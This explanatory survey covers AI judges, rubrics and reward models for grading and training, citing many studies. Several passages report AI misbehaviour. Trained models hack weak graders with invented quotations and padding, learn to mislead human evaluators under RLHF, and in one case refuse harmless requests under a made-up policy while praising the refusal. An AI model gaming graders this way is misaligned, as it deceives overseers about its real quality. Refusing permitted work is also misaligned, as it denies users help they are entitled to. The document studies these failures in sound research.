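*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) includes the full prompt for a judge that checks AI-written research reports. Each call contains the question the report was meant to answer, the report and one criterion. The judge must begin its reply with "yes" if the report clearly expresses the criterion's content, even in different words, or "no" if it covers the content only partly or not at all. It must then give a short justification.

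The launch rubric has six criteria, so a team could make six calls like this for each summary. It could also put all six criteria into one call, which costs less because the judge reads the material only once.

When a language model acting as judge answers "yes", the word doesn't show how close the model came to answering "no". The model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then picking one. If "yes" has a probability of 0.97 for one summary and 0.55 for another, both will probably pass, but the second is a borderline case. Some graders therefore use the probability of "yes" as the score, which gives a yes/no question some of the detail of a scale.

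### One question about a picture, or one for each element

Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, used this idea to grade pictures. Their method, VQAScore, gives a vision-language model the picture and a question such as "Does this figure show 'a cake with seven candles'? Please answer yes or no." The score is

VQAScore = P("Yes" | picture, question)

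The probability a model gives to "yes" is useful partly because some models answer yes too often. LLaVA-1.5, an open model, answered yes to 80% of a set of questions whose correct answer was no. Such a model can still give "yes" a higher probability for a correct picture than for a wrong one.

VQAScore is more accurate when a better model answers the question. Winoground is a test with pairs of pictures whose captions use the same words in a different order. The best version of VQAScore in 2024 matched both pictures and both captions correctly in 46% of cases on it, compared with 85.5% for people. *DEPICT* (Ramos, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same method reached 75.5% with a 2026 model.

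Soft-TIFA, the geometric-mean score that Kamath and colleagues designed for GenEval 2, uses a separate question for each element of the prompt. For "three pink pigs", the questions cover the pigs, their colour and their number.

Kamath and colleagues ran Soft-TIFA and VQAScore on the same vision-language model and compared their scores with people's verdicts on GenEval 2 pictures. Given one picture that people had passed and one that they had failed, Soft-TIFA scored the passed picture higher 94.5% of the time, and VQAScore did so 92.4% of the time. Soft-TIFA's lead was larger for pictures made from rewritten, more detailed prompts (94.4% versus 90.5%) than for those made from the original prompts (94.2% versus 93.5%).

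Soft-TIFA also seems to stay reliable for longer as new image models appear. Kamath and colleagues ran both methods with three vision-language models as judges, released between August 2024 and September 2025. VQAScore agreed well with people on pictures from image models older than the judge, but less well on pictures from newer ones. Soft-TIFA's agreement fell less, possibly because small questions are easier to answer about an unfamiliar kind of picture. Kamath and colleagues warn that Soft-TIFA may still drift from human judgment over a longer period.

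GenEval 2 suits Soft-TIFA, because its prompts come from templates that divide neatly into elements, and a picture passes only if every element is right. Ramos and colleagues tested both methods on other collections, with Qwen3.5-27B as the judge throughout. They used the version of Soft-TIFA that takes an ordinary average. The first three rows show the correlation with human ratings, and the last shows how often each method picked the right caption out of four:

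| Test | VQAScore | Soft-TIFA | DEPICT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI-Bench | 0.698 | 0.546 | 0.720 |
| TIFA160 | 0.737 | 0.762 | 0.780 |
| RichHF-18K | 0.656 | 0.636 | 0.667 |
| NegBench (captions with and without negation) | 84.7% | 19.1% | 86.9% |

Soft-TIFA did worse than random guessing on NegBench because it treats "yes" as the correct answer to every question. Suppose the bakery asks for a picture of a cake with no writing on it, and the question is "Is there writing on the cake?" For a correct picture, the probability of "yes" might be 0.05, so Soft-TIFA gives the picture almost no credit.

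DEPICT, the method that Ramos and colleagues propose, asks the same question a second time with only the caption. If the probability of "yes" is then 0.02, the chance that the two answers match is

0.05 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 0.93

so the picture gets nearly full credit. DEPICT averages these matches, giving more weight to questions that the caption clearly settles, and then averages the result with VQAScore. It had the highest correlation on all three collections of human ratings, although its lead over the better of the two older methods was statistically clear only on GenAI-Bench. One question about the whole picture preserves the context, while several small ones catch details, so using both is sensible when the extra calls are affordable.

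### Twenty-four exam questions

An exam answer is harder to grade than a picture of three pigs, but exam boards often publish the correct answer. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested whether cheap models can grade well when they have it. (This is a different Lin from the one behind VQAScore.)

The 24 open-ended questions came from Taiwanese national exams in eight subjects. A strong model, GPT-5.6 Sol, first extracted each question and any official answer and marking criteria the exam board had published. Two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, then answered the questions at three levels of reasoning effort, producing six answer sheets. Lin added a blank sheet and a sheet of official answers. Each of the same six combinations of model and effort then acted as a judge and graded all eight sheets three times, giving 3,456 grades.

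Differences between answers accounted for 95.6% of the variance in scores, and differences between judges for 0.2%. The rest came from particular judges scoring particular answers differently. More reasoning effort in answering raised Luna's scores by up to 14.3 percentage points, but more effort in judging changed the scores a judge gave by at most 0.6 points. More expensive judges, including Claude Opus 5, gave nearly the same scores as the cheap ones.

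Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions and had the six judges grade the answers again. Their reliability (the intraclass correlation) was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with only the official answer, so removing the criteria made no measurable difference. When Lin removed the official answer as well, reliability fell to 0.628 and the average mark rose by 7.4 percentage points.

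Reliability fell without the official answers, partly because the judges gave the answers they were grading more similar marks. The spread of marks shrank to about a third of its previous size on questions where a judge needed the official answer, but stayed the same on a mathematics question and a civics question that the judges could solve themselves. Reasoning effort also began to matter, because a judge without the official answer has to answer the question itself before it can grade other answers.

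The study shows that the judges agreed with one another, but not that they were right, because nobody compared their grades with a human examiner's. The blank sheet always got zero and the official answers averaged 99%, but these are easy cases. A judge that has the official answer in its prompt can give the official sheet full marks by matching the text. It's much harder to recognize a correct answer that uses a different method, or a wrong one that resembles the official answer.

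The judges' task was also made easier because 16 of the 24 questions had official answers. Most of the others were essays, and the judges gave all six models' essays nearly the same marks with or without a detailed rubric. The essays may have been equally good, or the judges may have been unable to tell which were better. The finding that criteria are redundant comes mainly from five questions on which the answers' marks differed substantially. For work without an official answer, the criteria may be the only written description of a good answer.

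### Research reports and coding agents

Peng and colleagues did compare model judges with people, on much longer material. Each of the 2,458 items in their test, RuVerBench, contains an AI system's output, one criterion and a human verdict on whether the output meets it. In 1,615 items, the output is a research report. These reports average about 7,100 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). In the other 843, it is a record of a coding agent's work, including its messages, the tools it used and the results. These records average 49,400 tokens.

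Two groups of people labelled every item independently. They agreed on 90.4% of the items, and the researchers settled the rest by checking the evidence again. The work took about 500 hours.

Raw accuracy would be misleading here, because the coding agents had met 698 of the 843 criteria. A judge that always said yes would be right 83% of the time. Peng and colleagues therefore use

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of met criteria accepted + share of unmet criteria rejected)

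which is 50% for a judge that always says yes. They calculated it for each type of criterion and averaged the results. On research reports, the best of the 18 judges was Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 94.7%. On coding agents, it was GPT-5.4 with 89.4%.

| Type of criterion | Best judge overall | Median of 18 judges |
|---|---|---|
| Reports: format | 95.6% | 94% |
| Reports: numbers and dates | 93.8% | 91% |
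| Reports: facts | 93.8% | 89% |
| Reports: logic | 95.7% | 87% |
| Coding: planning | 92.6% | 81% |
| Coding: the requested task | 86.4% | 81% |
| Coding: use of tools | 89.7% | 76% |
| Coding: system and project rules | 88.9% | 76% |

The typical judge was best at checking a report's format and worst at checking its logic. When grading coding agents, it had the most trouble with criteria about tools and rules. Format can often be checked in one place, while a rule may apply at any point in a long record. In one example, hidden instructions told an assistant never to reveal secret keys and never to mention that rule. When a user asked for a key, the assistant refused but explained that the workspace had a strict rule against exposing secrets. The judge passed the assistant because it had kept the key safe, even though the criterion was about keeping the instructions hidden.

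The two groups of trained people averaged 94.5% on reports and 90.5% on coding agents, about the same as the best judges. These averages slightly overstate human accuracy, because whenever the two groups agreed, their shared verdict counted as correct. On coding agents, the hired annotators scored 94.8% and the internal group 86.2%, so the best judge was better than the internal group but clearly worse than the hired annotators.

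Even 89.4% is too low for some uses. If a judge wrongly rejected 10.6% of the criteria an agent had met, and the errors were independent, an agent that met all ten criteria on a rubric that requires all ten would pass only 33% of the time. Real work may also be harder to grade than RuVerBench, because Peng and colleagues removed criteria that were ambiguous or that nobody could verify from the material.

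The best judges often failed on different items. Any two of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 shared, on average, only 16.1% of their errors on reports and 20.6% on coding agents. The judges made some errors by accepting partial evidence and others by demanding something the criterion didn't mention. GPT-5.4 was strict with coding agents but lenient with reports, while Claude was the reverse. These differences suggest that a majority vote among different models would remove many errors, though Peng and colleagues tested only repeated votes by the same model. Repeated votes helped, especially on coding agents, but nearly all of the gain came from the first three to five.

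When a single call contained four or five criteria, all six judges tested lost accuracy on the long coding records, often by more than ten points. On reports, the changes in accuracy were small and went in both directions.

### How close do the marks come to an expert's?

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, compares numerical marks given by model judges with those given by experts. The material marked was school essays, answers to specialized biology questions, logs of agents trying to order DNA, and chatbots' replies to harmful requests. The report measures error as the average distance between the judge's mark and the experts' mark, as a percentage of the scale.

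The simplest method, one call with the experts' own rubric, was usually the best. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the error was 3.8% on the DNA logs, 9.8% on the harmful requests, 12.0% on biology and 13.4% on essays. On the essays' scale of 1 to 6, 13.4% is roughly two thirds of a point. Dev and colleagues also report error reductions of 9 to 25 percentage points compared with weaker model judges. One of these, an older model built for grading, had an error of 34.6% on the harmful requests.

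Non-expert graders had an error of 15.9% on a sample of the essays and 18.7% on biology. Each subject had only three of them, and the model's lead on biology was no longer statistically significant once Dev and colleagues allowed for differences between individual graders. Grading 47 essays took one person about five hours and cost $300, while GPT-4.1 took ten seconds and cost 19 cents.

More elaborate methods often made grading less accurate. When a model rewrote the rubric for the harmful requests, GPT-4.1's error rose from 9.8% to 43.6%. Asking about each required item in a separate call helped some weaker judges on biology, and cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5%. It didn't help GPT-4.1, whose error went from 12.0% to 14.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. So separate calls are probably most useful when the judge is weak or the material is very long, as with Peng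 and colleagues' coding agents.

The models used as judges in this study are now old. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 model judges and found that kappa rose from 0.309 for GPT-4o to 0.606 for GPT-5.4. Current models would probably come closer to the experts' marks, but a team grading biology still needs some expert marks to find out how close.

### Length, position and family

Judges can favour long answers, answers in a certain position, and answers from models in their own family. *Reliability without Validity* found a length bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of conversational tasks. This is roughly a tenth of the effects that studies reported around 2023.

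*Judging the Judges* (2026) used a more demanding test, pairing an answer with an expanded version that was no better. On a scale where zero means no preference, three judges still leaned towards the padded answer, by 0.24 to 0.44, while Claude leaned slightly towards the shorter one, by 0.12. All four usually correctly preferred a complete answer to one cut to about 40% of its length.

In Lin's exam study, longer answers to the same question got higher marks, with a typical correlation of 0.60 to 0.74. They may also have covered more of what the rubric required, so the correlation alone doesn't establish a bias towards length. Claude Sonnet 5's answers were 2.3 times as long as Luna's, yet the two models' average marks differed by less than one percentage point, which is reasonable evidence against a large bonus for length. But Lin didn't test whether the same judges would favour long answers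 without a rubric, so we can't tell from the study whether the rubric removed the bias.

A judge can also prefer a long answer because it contains more information, even if the information is wrong. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested judges on pairs of answers about images. When the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of the pairs, the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the share of such pairs rose to 50%, their accuracy fell to slightly above chance. If the two accuracies were 66% and 52%, for example, the judges would have been right on about 91% of the pairs where the more informative answer was correct and only 13% of the others.

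Rubrics don't remove position bias, because the possible grades are also listed in an order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) found that model judges favour grades at certain positions in the list. When a judge grades several criteria in one call, the order of the criteria also changes the scores. Shuffling the options a few times and averaging the results reduced the error for most models.

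A language model judge can favor outputs from its own model family even when every criterion in the rubric is objective. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used tests of programming and instruction-following in which a program can check every criterion. When an output failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if the output was their own. On HealthBench, whose criteria are more subjective, this preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. Using several judges reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

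Lin found no own-family preference, but the exam study could easily have missed one of this size. The models earned about 87% of the marks, so there were few failures to overlook. If a judge wrongly passed 10% of another family's failures and 15% of its own family's, this bias would raise its own family's average by less than one percentage point. Official answers may well reduce the bias, since they leave the judge less to decide, but nobody has shown this by adding and removing them in a test like Pombal and colleagues'.

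### Reading an answer off the page

A model judge can be trusted most when it can read the answer to a criterion directly from the output or find it by comparing the output with a reference. If it has to work out the answer, it needs much of the ability that the original task required. This explains why Lin's judges didn't need an official answer for a mathematics problem they could solve, but did need one elsewhere.

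Subject matter makes a similar difference. In *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026), older models applied rubrics written by people. The models' scores correlated with human scores at about 0.8 to 0.9 on conversations and helpful replies, but below 0.3 on summaries of biomedical research. The models judged clarity and engagement well but were much worse at judging whether the content was correct.

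A team can sometimes turn a hard criterion into an easy one by doing part of the work in advance. Someone who attended the launch meeting could write down its only decision, which was to move the launch to 17 March, and note that the budget was still open. The judge could then compare each summary with these two lines of notes instead of searching the whole transcript. The notes take a few minutes to write and would work for every model's summary of that meeting, but each new meeting would need its own.

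## Does a grade still measure quality once models are trained on it?

A model judge that grades meeting summaries can also help to train the model that writes them. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a grader scores them, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call the score a reward. In a common version called GRPO, the model answers the same prompt several times, often 8 or 16, and training compares each answer with the rest of its group:

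advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage less likely.

A false pass does more damage in training than in an ordinary test because, besides adding one undeserved point, it makes the model produce more outputs with the same fault.

### A grader with one blind spot

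Suppose a model has to answer a hard question about the launch meeting. At first, 5% of its answers are right, 10% are wrong but contain an invented quotation from the transcript, and 85% are plainly wrong. The grader accepts 90% of the right answers and none of the plainly wrong ones. It never checks quotations, so it accepts every answer with an invented one. In a simplified version of training, each round's answers have the same mix as the answers that passed in the round before:

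| Rounds of training | Right answers | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 31% | 97% |
| 10 | 15% | 98.5% |
| 20 | 6% | 99.4% |

Quality rises at first, because training removes the plainly wrong answers. Then answers with invented quotations replace the right ones, because the grader passes them slightly more often. The pass rate rises throughout. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that the reward goes up because the model learns to produce outputs the grader overrates, while their real quality stalls or falls.

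Training can reinforce an exploitable answer only if the model already produces one occasionally. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) uses measurements from before training to predict which of a judge's weaknesses a model will exploit first. In one of its runs, only 5 of the model's 76,800 sampled answers were of the exploitable kinds, and exploitation never became common.

### People as the source of the reward

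In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from people's verdicts. People are too slow to grade every output during training, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict the verdicts people would give.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training a model on a grade makes its errors harder to spot. They trained small models, now very old, to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. For the stories, they tried two reward models, one specific to the task and one based on general preferences. Programs were rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, which imitated how people checked code. Then 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program.

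| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. The evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the change. Some of the wrong programs passed every test the students wrote.

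Later work makes these numbers look less typical of ordinary training. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) reports that the original code cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the story at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but couldn't check whether the answer was right.

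They repeated the training for the general reward with a newer model and the full story available to both models. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the story again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the cuts alone can't explain the original result. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain in the other two settings.

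*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They defend withholding the story as a realistic stand-in for people who have no time to check a long source, which is a fair description of some human grading. The 2024 results are good evidence that a reward that can't detect errors can make those errors more convincing, but weak evidence about how often this happens when the grader has the information it needs.

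### Eighteen questions per picture

Rubrics can supply rewards for work that has no single right answer. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) describe a current system for images in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. Most of them work at Arena, whose website asks people to compare two outputs without knowing which models made them.

A language model broke 10,000 prompts into 182,230 yes/no questions, about 18 per prompt. The reward is the share of a prompt's questions answered yes. Some questions depend on others. For the llama picture from Scott Alexander's bet, one question might be whether there is a llama and another whether its tail has a bell. If the judge finds no llama, the system scores the bell question as a no without asking it. A missing llama therefore lowers the reward more than a missing bell, which seems right.

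Ban and colleagues combined this with a preference model trained on about five million of Arena's votes, which rewards pictures that people like overall. They also added 26,213 questions about unwanted content, such as extra objects, which count only when the prompt calls for strict adherence. A model judge then compared the results with pictures from the original model, FLUX.2-dev:

| Reward | Win rate against the original model |
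|---|---|
| Yes/no questions only | 36.6% |
| Preference model only | 50.7% |
| Both | 58.9% |
| Both, plus the questions about unwanted content | 64.2% |

The pictures lost detail and the styles that prompts asked for when the model was trained on the questions alone. Training on the preference model alone eventually made the pictures worse, though the reward kept rising.

Ban and colleagues examined 205 of the best model's failures to find out what the combined reward had missed. The two recurring faults were garbled lettering that nobody had requested and a photographic look in pictures that should have had another style. They built a detector for each. If a detector finds its fault, the picture loses any positive reward from the preference model. A picture without the fault gets no extra reward, so the model can't gain points just by passing the detector. This veto gave a win rate of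 63.5%, compared with 52.6% when the detectors' verdicts counted as extra points.

The 63.5% win rate with detectors is no improvement on the 64.2% without them. The two models failed on largely different prompts, and averaging their weights (the numbers that training adjusts) raised the win rate to 66.0%.

People on Arena's site then voted on the pictures. FLUX.2-dev's score rose by 69 points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 60% of comparisons with the original. A second model, Ideogram 4, gained about 20 points, not much more than the margin of error. Blind votes are better evidence than a model judge's verdicts, but the preference model had learned from votes on the same site, so other people might see a smaller improvement. Ban and colleagues report only one training run for each version, and nobody checked the yes/no questions about the prompts by hand.

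### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

Researchers can look for signs that a model is exploiting a text rubric by regrading the same answers with stronger judges. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues did this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) for a small model they trained on medical and science questions. Every 25 training steps, they counted how many of the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to mark as met were marked as unmet by all three stronger judges.

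| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end, most of the apparent progress in the weak judge's grades came from false passes. The most common kind, about a third of them, occurred when a criterion required two things and the answer supplied only one. Splitting such criteria might prevent many false passes, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this.

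Training with a stronger judge didn't fix the gaps in the rubric. In the medical run with the strong training judge, the three other judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On a scale of 1 to 7, they rated the trained model's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

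The rubrics probably encouraged this. About 90% of their weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and a model can often earn those points by writing more. Less than 9% depended on avoiding faults or being correct, as the launch rubric's question about invented decisions does. The evidence is only correlational, and no doctors compared the answers, but it gives rubric authors a good reason to include criteria for what an answer must leave out.

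In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same rise and fall as in the invented-quotation example. In their medical run, the training judge's score climbed to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. In science, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak, and answers late in training were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

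Their remedy leaves out a random part of the rubric at each step, so that no single trick always raises the score. Dropping about half the criteria reduced the fall in science to 16.4 points. Stopping training near the peak would have reduced the fall further, but the training judge's score did not show where the peak was.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to find it without a second judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In training with the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking midway, within 100 steps of when the stronger judges' scores peaked.

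### Criteria that every answer meets

A criterion has no effect on training when all the answers to a prompt meet it or none do. If all eight answers meet a criterion worth 3 points, for example, every reward includes the same 3 points, and subtracting the group's average removes them. In one medical training run, *RuACT* (2026) found that all the answers met the criterion in 35.7% of cases and none did in 25.2%, so about 61% of the judge's checks had no effect on training. The share was close to 60% at every checkpoint, not just late in training.

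Answers that all meet a criterion can still differ in quality. A separate judge found such differences in 71% of the cases that *RuACT* checked. The method therefore splits criteria that every answer meets into finer ones that only some answers meet. For criteria that no answer meets, it shows the requirement to a copy of the model and trains the original on the copy's guidance. Together, the two changes raised a small model's average on four tests from 56.5% to 59.1%.

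In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang and colleagues found that giving extra weight to the criteria that still separate answers did worse than no remedy. They suspect that the extra weight concentrates training on the criteria the model is learning to exploit. Like a saturated test, a criterion that every answer meets is still worth keeping in case later answers fail it.

Developers can also add criteria for faults that nobody foresaw. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) derives them during training by comparing pairs of answers, and reports gains of up to 8 points over fixed human-written rubrics. In *DR Tulu* (2025), a model for writing research reports began including irrelevant Python code, which became rarer once new criteria penalized it.

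The timing of rubric revisions seems to matter. *MetaRubric* (2026) retrained models with the finished rubric from the start, and they recovered only 5.0% and 20.7% of the gains from revising it during training. A criterion aimed at an error that appears late in training may be of little use to a model that doesn't make that error yet.

A changing rubric also makes scores from different stages hard to compare. To address this, *RARE* (2026), which trains models to write video scripts, continued training from the same checkpoint twice, once with the old rubric and once with a revised one. The revised rubric led to better scripts under fixed measures in all three comparisons, though each lasted only 20 training steps.

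### Judges that reason before scoring

A stronger judge might seem to make many of these repairs unnecessary. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues compared judges that write out their reasoning before scoring with judges that score immediately. Both kinds learned from scores given by a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, which later served as a separate judge of the models they trained.

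Before training, the two kinds of judge agreed almost equally well with the separate judge (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.88 for a large judge without reasoning and 0.89 for a smaller one with it). They gave very different results in training, where models trained on the judges without reasoning earned nearly the maximum reward while the separate judge's scores fell. Using larger judges only delayed this, and giving the largest one a rubric for each prompt didn't prevent it. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) likewise found that models exploited weaker judges sooner than stronger ones from the same family.

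With the reasoning judges, the separate judge's scores kept rising too. But when Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from one of the trained models, they found that it used the same trick throughout. It refused harmless requests, made up a policy that forbade them, and added text that praised the refusal.

The outputs got undeservedly high grades from the training judge and the separate judge, and also from GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. On the creative-writing portion of Arena-Hard, which GPT-4.1 grades, the model beat the baseline about 90% of the time and ranked above Gemini 2.5. Rewriting the separate judge's instructions to target the trick didn't help. Two other models trained the same way did less well on Arena-Hard. Newer judges may detect this trick, but a model trained against them could learn another.

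The separate judge may have failed partly because the training judges had learned to imitate its reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained judges without that reasoning, the resulting models earned high scores from the judge used in training but not from the separate one. A grader used for evaluation should therefore have as little as possible in common with the one that supplies the reward. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel, with judges from three companies, is a sensible design, though GPT-4.1's verdicts show that an independent judge can still fail.

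Human audit worked here because a refusal is easy to distinguish from an essay. Wen and colleagues warn that spot checks can miss errors that training has made convincing.

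## How do you check a cheap grader and tell when to change method?

Suppose a model judge grades 1,000 meeting summaries and accepts 93% of them. To learn how far to trust that figure, the team needs a smaller set of summaries that people have graded carefully. The judge grades these too, and the team counts its mistakes separately for good and bad summaries. If the judge accepts 96 of 100 good summaries and 10 of 100 bad ones, its false-fail rate is 4% and its false-pass rate is 10%. The same test works for a script or a colleague who only skims the output.

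### Why accuracy misleads

People often combine the two error rates into a single accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right. But accuracy also depends on how many of the outputs were bad. Asgari and colleagues' model-written rubric, which failed security reports for leaving out unrequested advice, passed 5.6% of correct reports and caught 98.6% of flawed ones. On a set that is 90% flawed, its accuracy is

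0.9 × 98.6% + 0.1 × 5.6% ≈ 89%

On a balanced set, this rubric's accuracy is 52%, close to chance. Teams often build test sets by planting errors, so most of the items are flawed. When more than about 80% of the items are flawed, this rubric is more accurate than the hand-written one that passed almost every correct report.

Conversely, if most outputs in the set are good, a grader that accepts everything scores well, as it would have on Peng and colleagues' records of coding agents. A random sample also contains too few bad outputs to measure the false-pass rate. In an example from Jarmak's *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), 100 random outputs include about two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 points.

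A team can look for bad outputs where they are common, such as among the judge's rejections, but it then has to weight the counts. Say the judge accepts 930 summaries and rejects 70. People check all 70 rejected summaries and find 33 bad ones, then check 70 of the accepted summaries and find 2 bad ones. Those 2 came from a sample of 70 out of 930, so they represent about 27 bad summaries. The judge therefore accepted about 27 of 60 bad summaries, a false-pass rate of about 45%. Without weighting, the rate would appear to be 2 of 35, or 6%.

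The trusted labels can be wrong too. In *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), AI agents audited 19 spreadsheet tasks where different models' attempts had exposed a problem with the rubric, and found that the benchmark's own reference answer was wrong on 11. These tasks were already suspect, so the share of wrong answers in the whole benchmark is probably much lower. When a grader and a label disagree, somebody should recheck the label before counting a mistake against the grader.

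### Correcting the pass rate

If a team knows both error rates, it can work back from the observed pass rate to the true one. The judge accepts most of the good outputs and some of the bad ones, so

observed rate = true rate × (rate at which good outputs pass) + (1 − true rate) × (false-pass rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − false-pass rate) / (rate at which good outputs pass − false-pass rate)

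Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for model judges. With 93% observed, 96% of good summaries passing and a false-pass rate of 10%, the true rate is

(0.93 − 0.10) / (0.96 − 0.10) = 96.5%

Now suppose the model's remaining errors are subtler, and the judge accepts half of the bad summaries. The same observed rate then gives

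(0.93 − 0.50) / (0.96 − 0.50) = 93.5%

The share of bad summaries is 6.5% instead of 3.5%, nearly twice as high, although the judge's pass rate hasn't changed.

A rise like this is plausible. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors of different severity in astrophysics and machine-learning papers, and almost every AI reviewer caught more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones. Three of the better systems caught 57–73% of the subtlest errors.

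The same algebra can set a threshold for releasing a product, as *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does for failure rates. If the team requires 95% of summaries to be good, the judge must accept at least 91.7% of them when its false-pass rate is 10%, or 93.7% when that rate is 50%. An observed acceptance rate of 93% would meet only the first threshold.

The correction fails if a grader passes every output, good or bad, because the formula then divides zero by zero. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand. Its automated check flagged none of 100 conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them.

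In a larger set of 220 conversations, that system's model judge flagged a suspected bug in 125. But the check that could block a release did not use the judge's notes or scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. Teams should therefore measure the error rates of the whole system, including any steps after the judge's verdict.

### How labels widen the interval

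The error rates are themselves estimates from a limited number of labels, which adds to the usual sampling error in a pass rate. Lee and colleagues give a formula with one term for each source of uncertainty. Leaving out their small-sample adjustments, it is

SE² = [p(1 − p)/n + t²g(1 − g)/G + (1 − t)²f(1 − f)/B] / (g − f)²

Here p is the observed pass rate on n outputs, and t is the corrected rate. The judge accepts a share g of the G labelled good outputs and a share f of the B labelled bad ones. Dividing by (g − f)² increases all the uncertainty, especially when the judge barely distinguishes good outputs from bad ones.

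The table applies this to the harder case above, with a 50% false-pass rate, 1,000 judged summaries and 200 human labels:

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate, uncorrected | 93.0% | ±1.6 points, ignoring the judge's errors |
| Correction from 100 good and 100 bad labelled summaries | 93.5% | ±8.6 points |
| People grade 200 random summaries, no judge | 93.5% | ±3.4 points |
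| The same 200 random labels, adjusted with the judge's verdicts | 93.5% | ±3.1 points |

The correction removes the bias but is much less precise than using the human verdicts alone. About four fifths of its uncertainty comes from estimating how often the judge passes good summaries, because nearly all the summaries are good. Lee and colleagues therefore advise labelling more good outputs when the pass rate is high. Labelling 170 good and 30 bad summaries would reduce the margin to 7.4 points, still about twice that of the human sample.

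Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats human grading with the same number of labels. If a judge is right about 90% of good outputs and 90% of bad ones, the correction wins only when the true pass rate is between about 17% and 83%, even with unlimited outputs to judge. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Arena's website was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval, an easier test. A team whose model passes 95% of the time is usually better off using its labels on a random sample of that model's outputs.

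The judge can still help a little. The last row of the table uses a version of prediction-powered inference, which starts from the pass rate in the random sample that people graded. It then compares the judge's acceptance rate in that sample with its rate overall, and adjusts the estimate by part of the difference. The adjustment shrinks when the judge is poor. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found this method more precise than the 1978 correction.

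Keeping the judge's numerical scores can help more than correcting its yes/no answers. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) calibrated the scores with a small labelled set. On nearly 10,000 human preferences between pairs of answers, their intervals were about a ninth as wide as those from the yes/no correction. The gain will be smaller if a judge's scores add little information to its yes or no.

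### Labels from an older model

Lee and colleagues show that a team can measure a judge's two error rates once and reuse them for new models, even if the share of good outputs changes, as long as the error rates stay the same. But the change from a 10% to a 50% false-pass rate breaks that condition. A team using labels from the older model would report 96.5% when the true rate is 93.5%.

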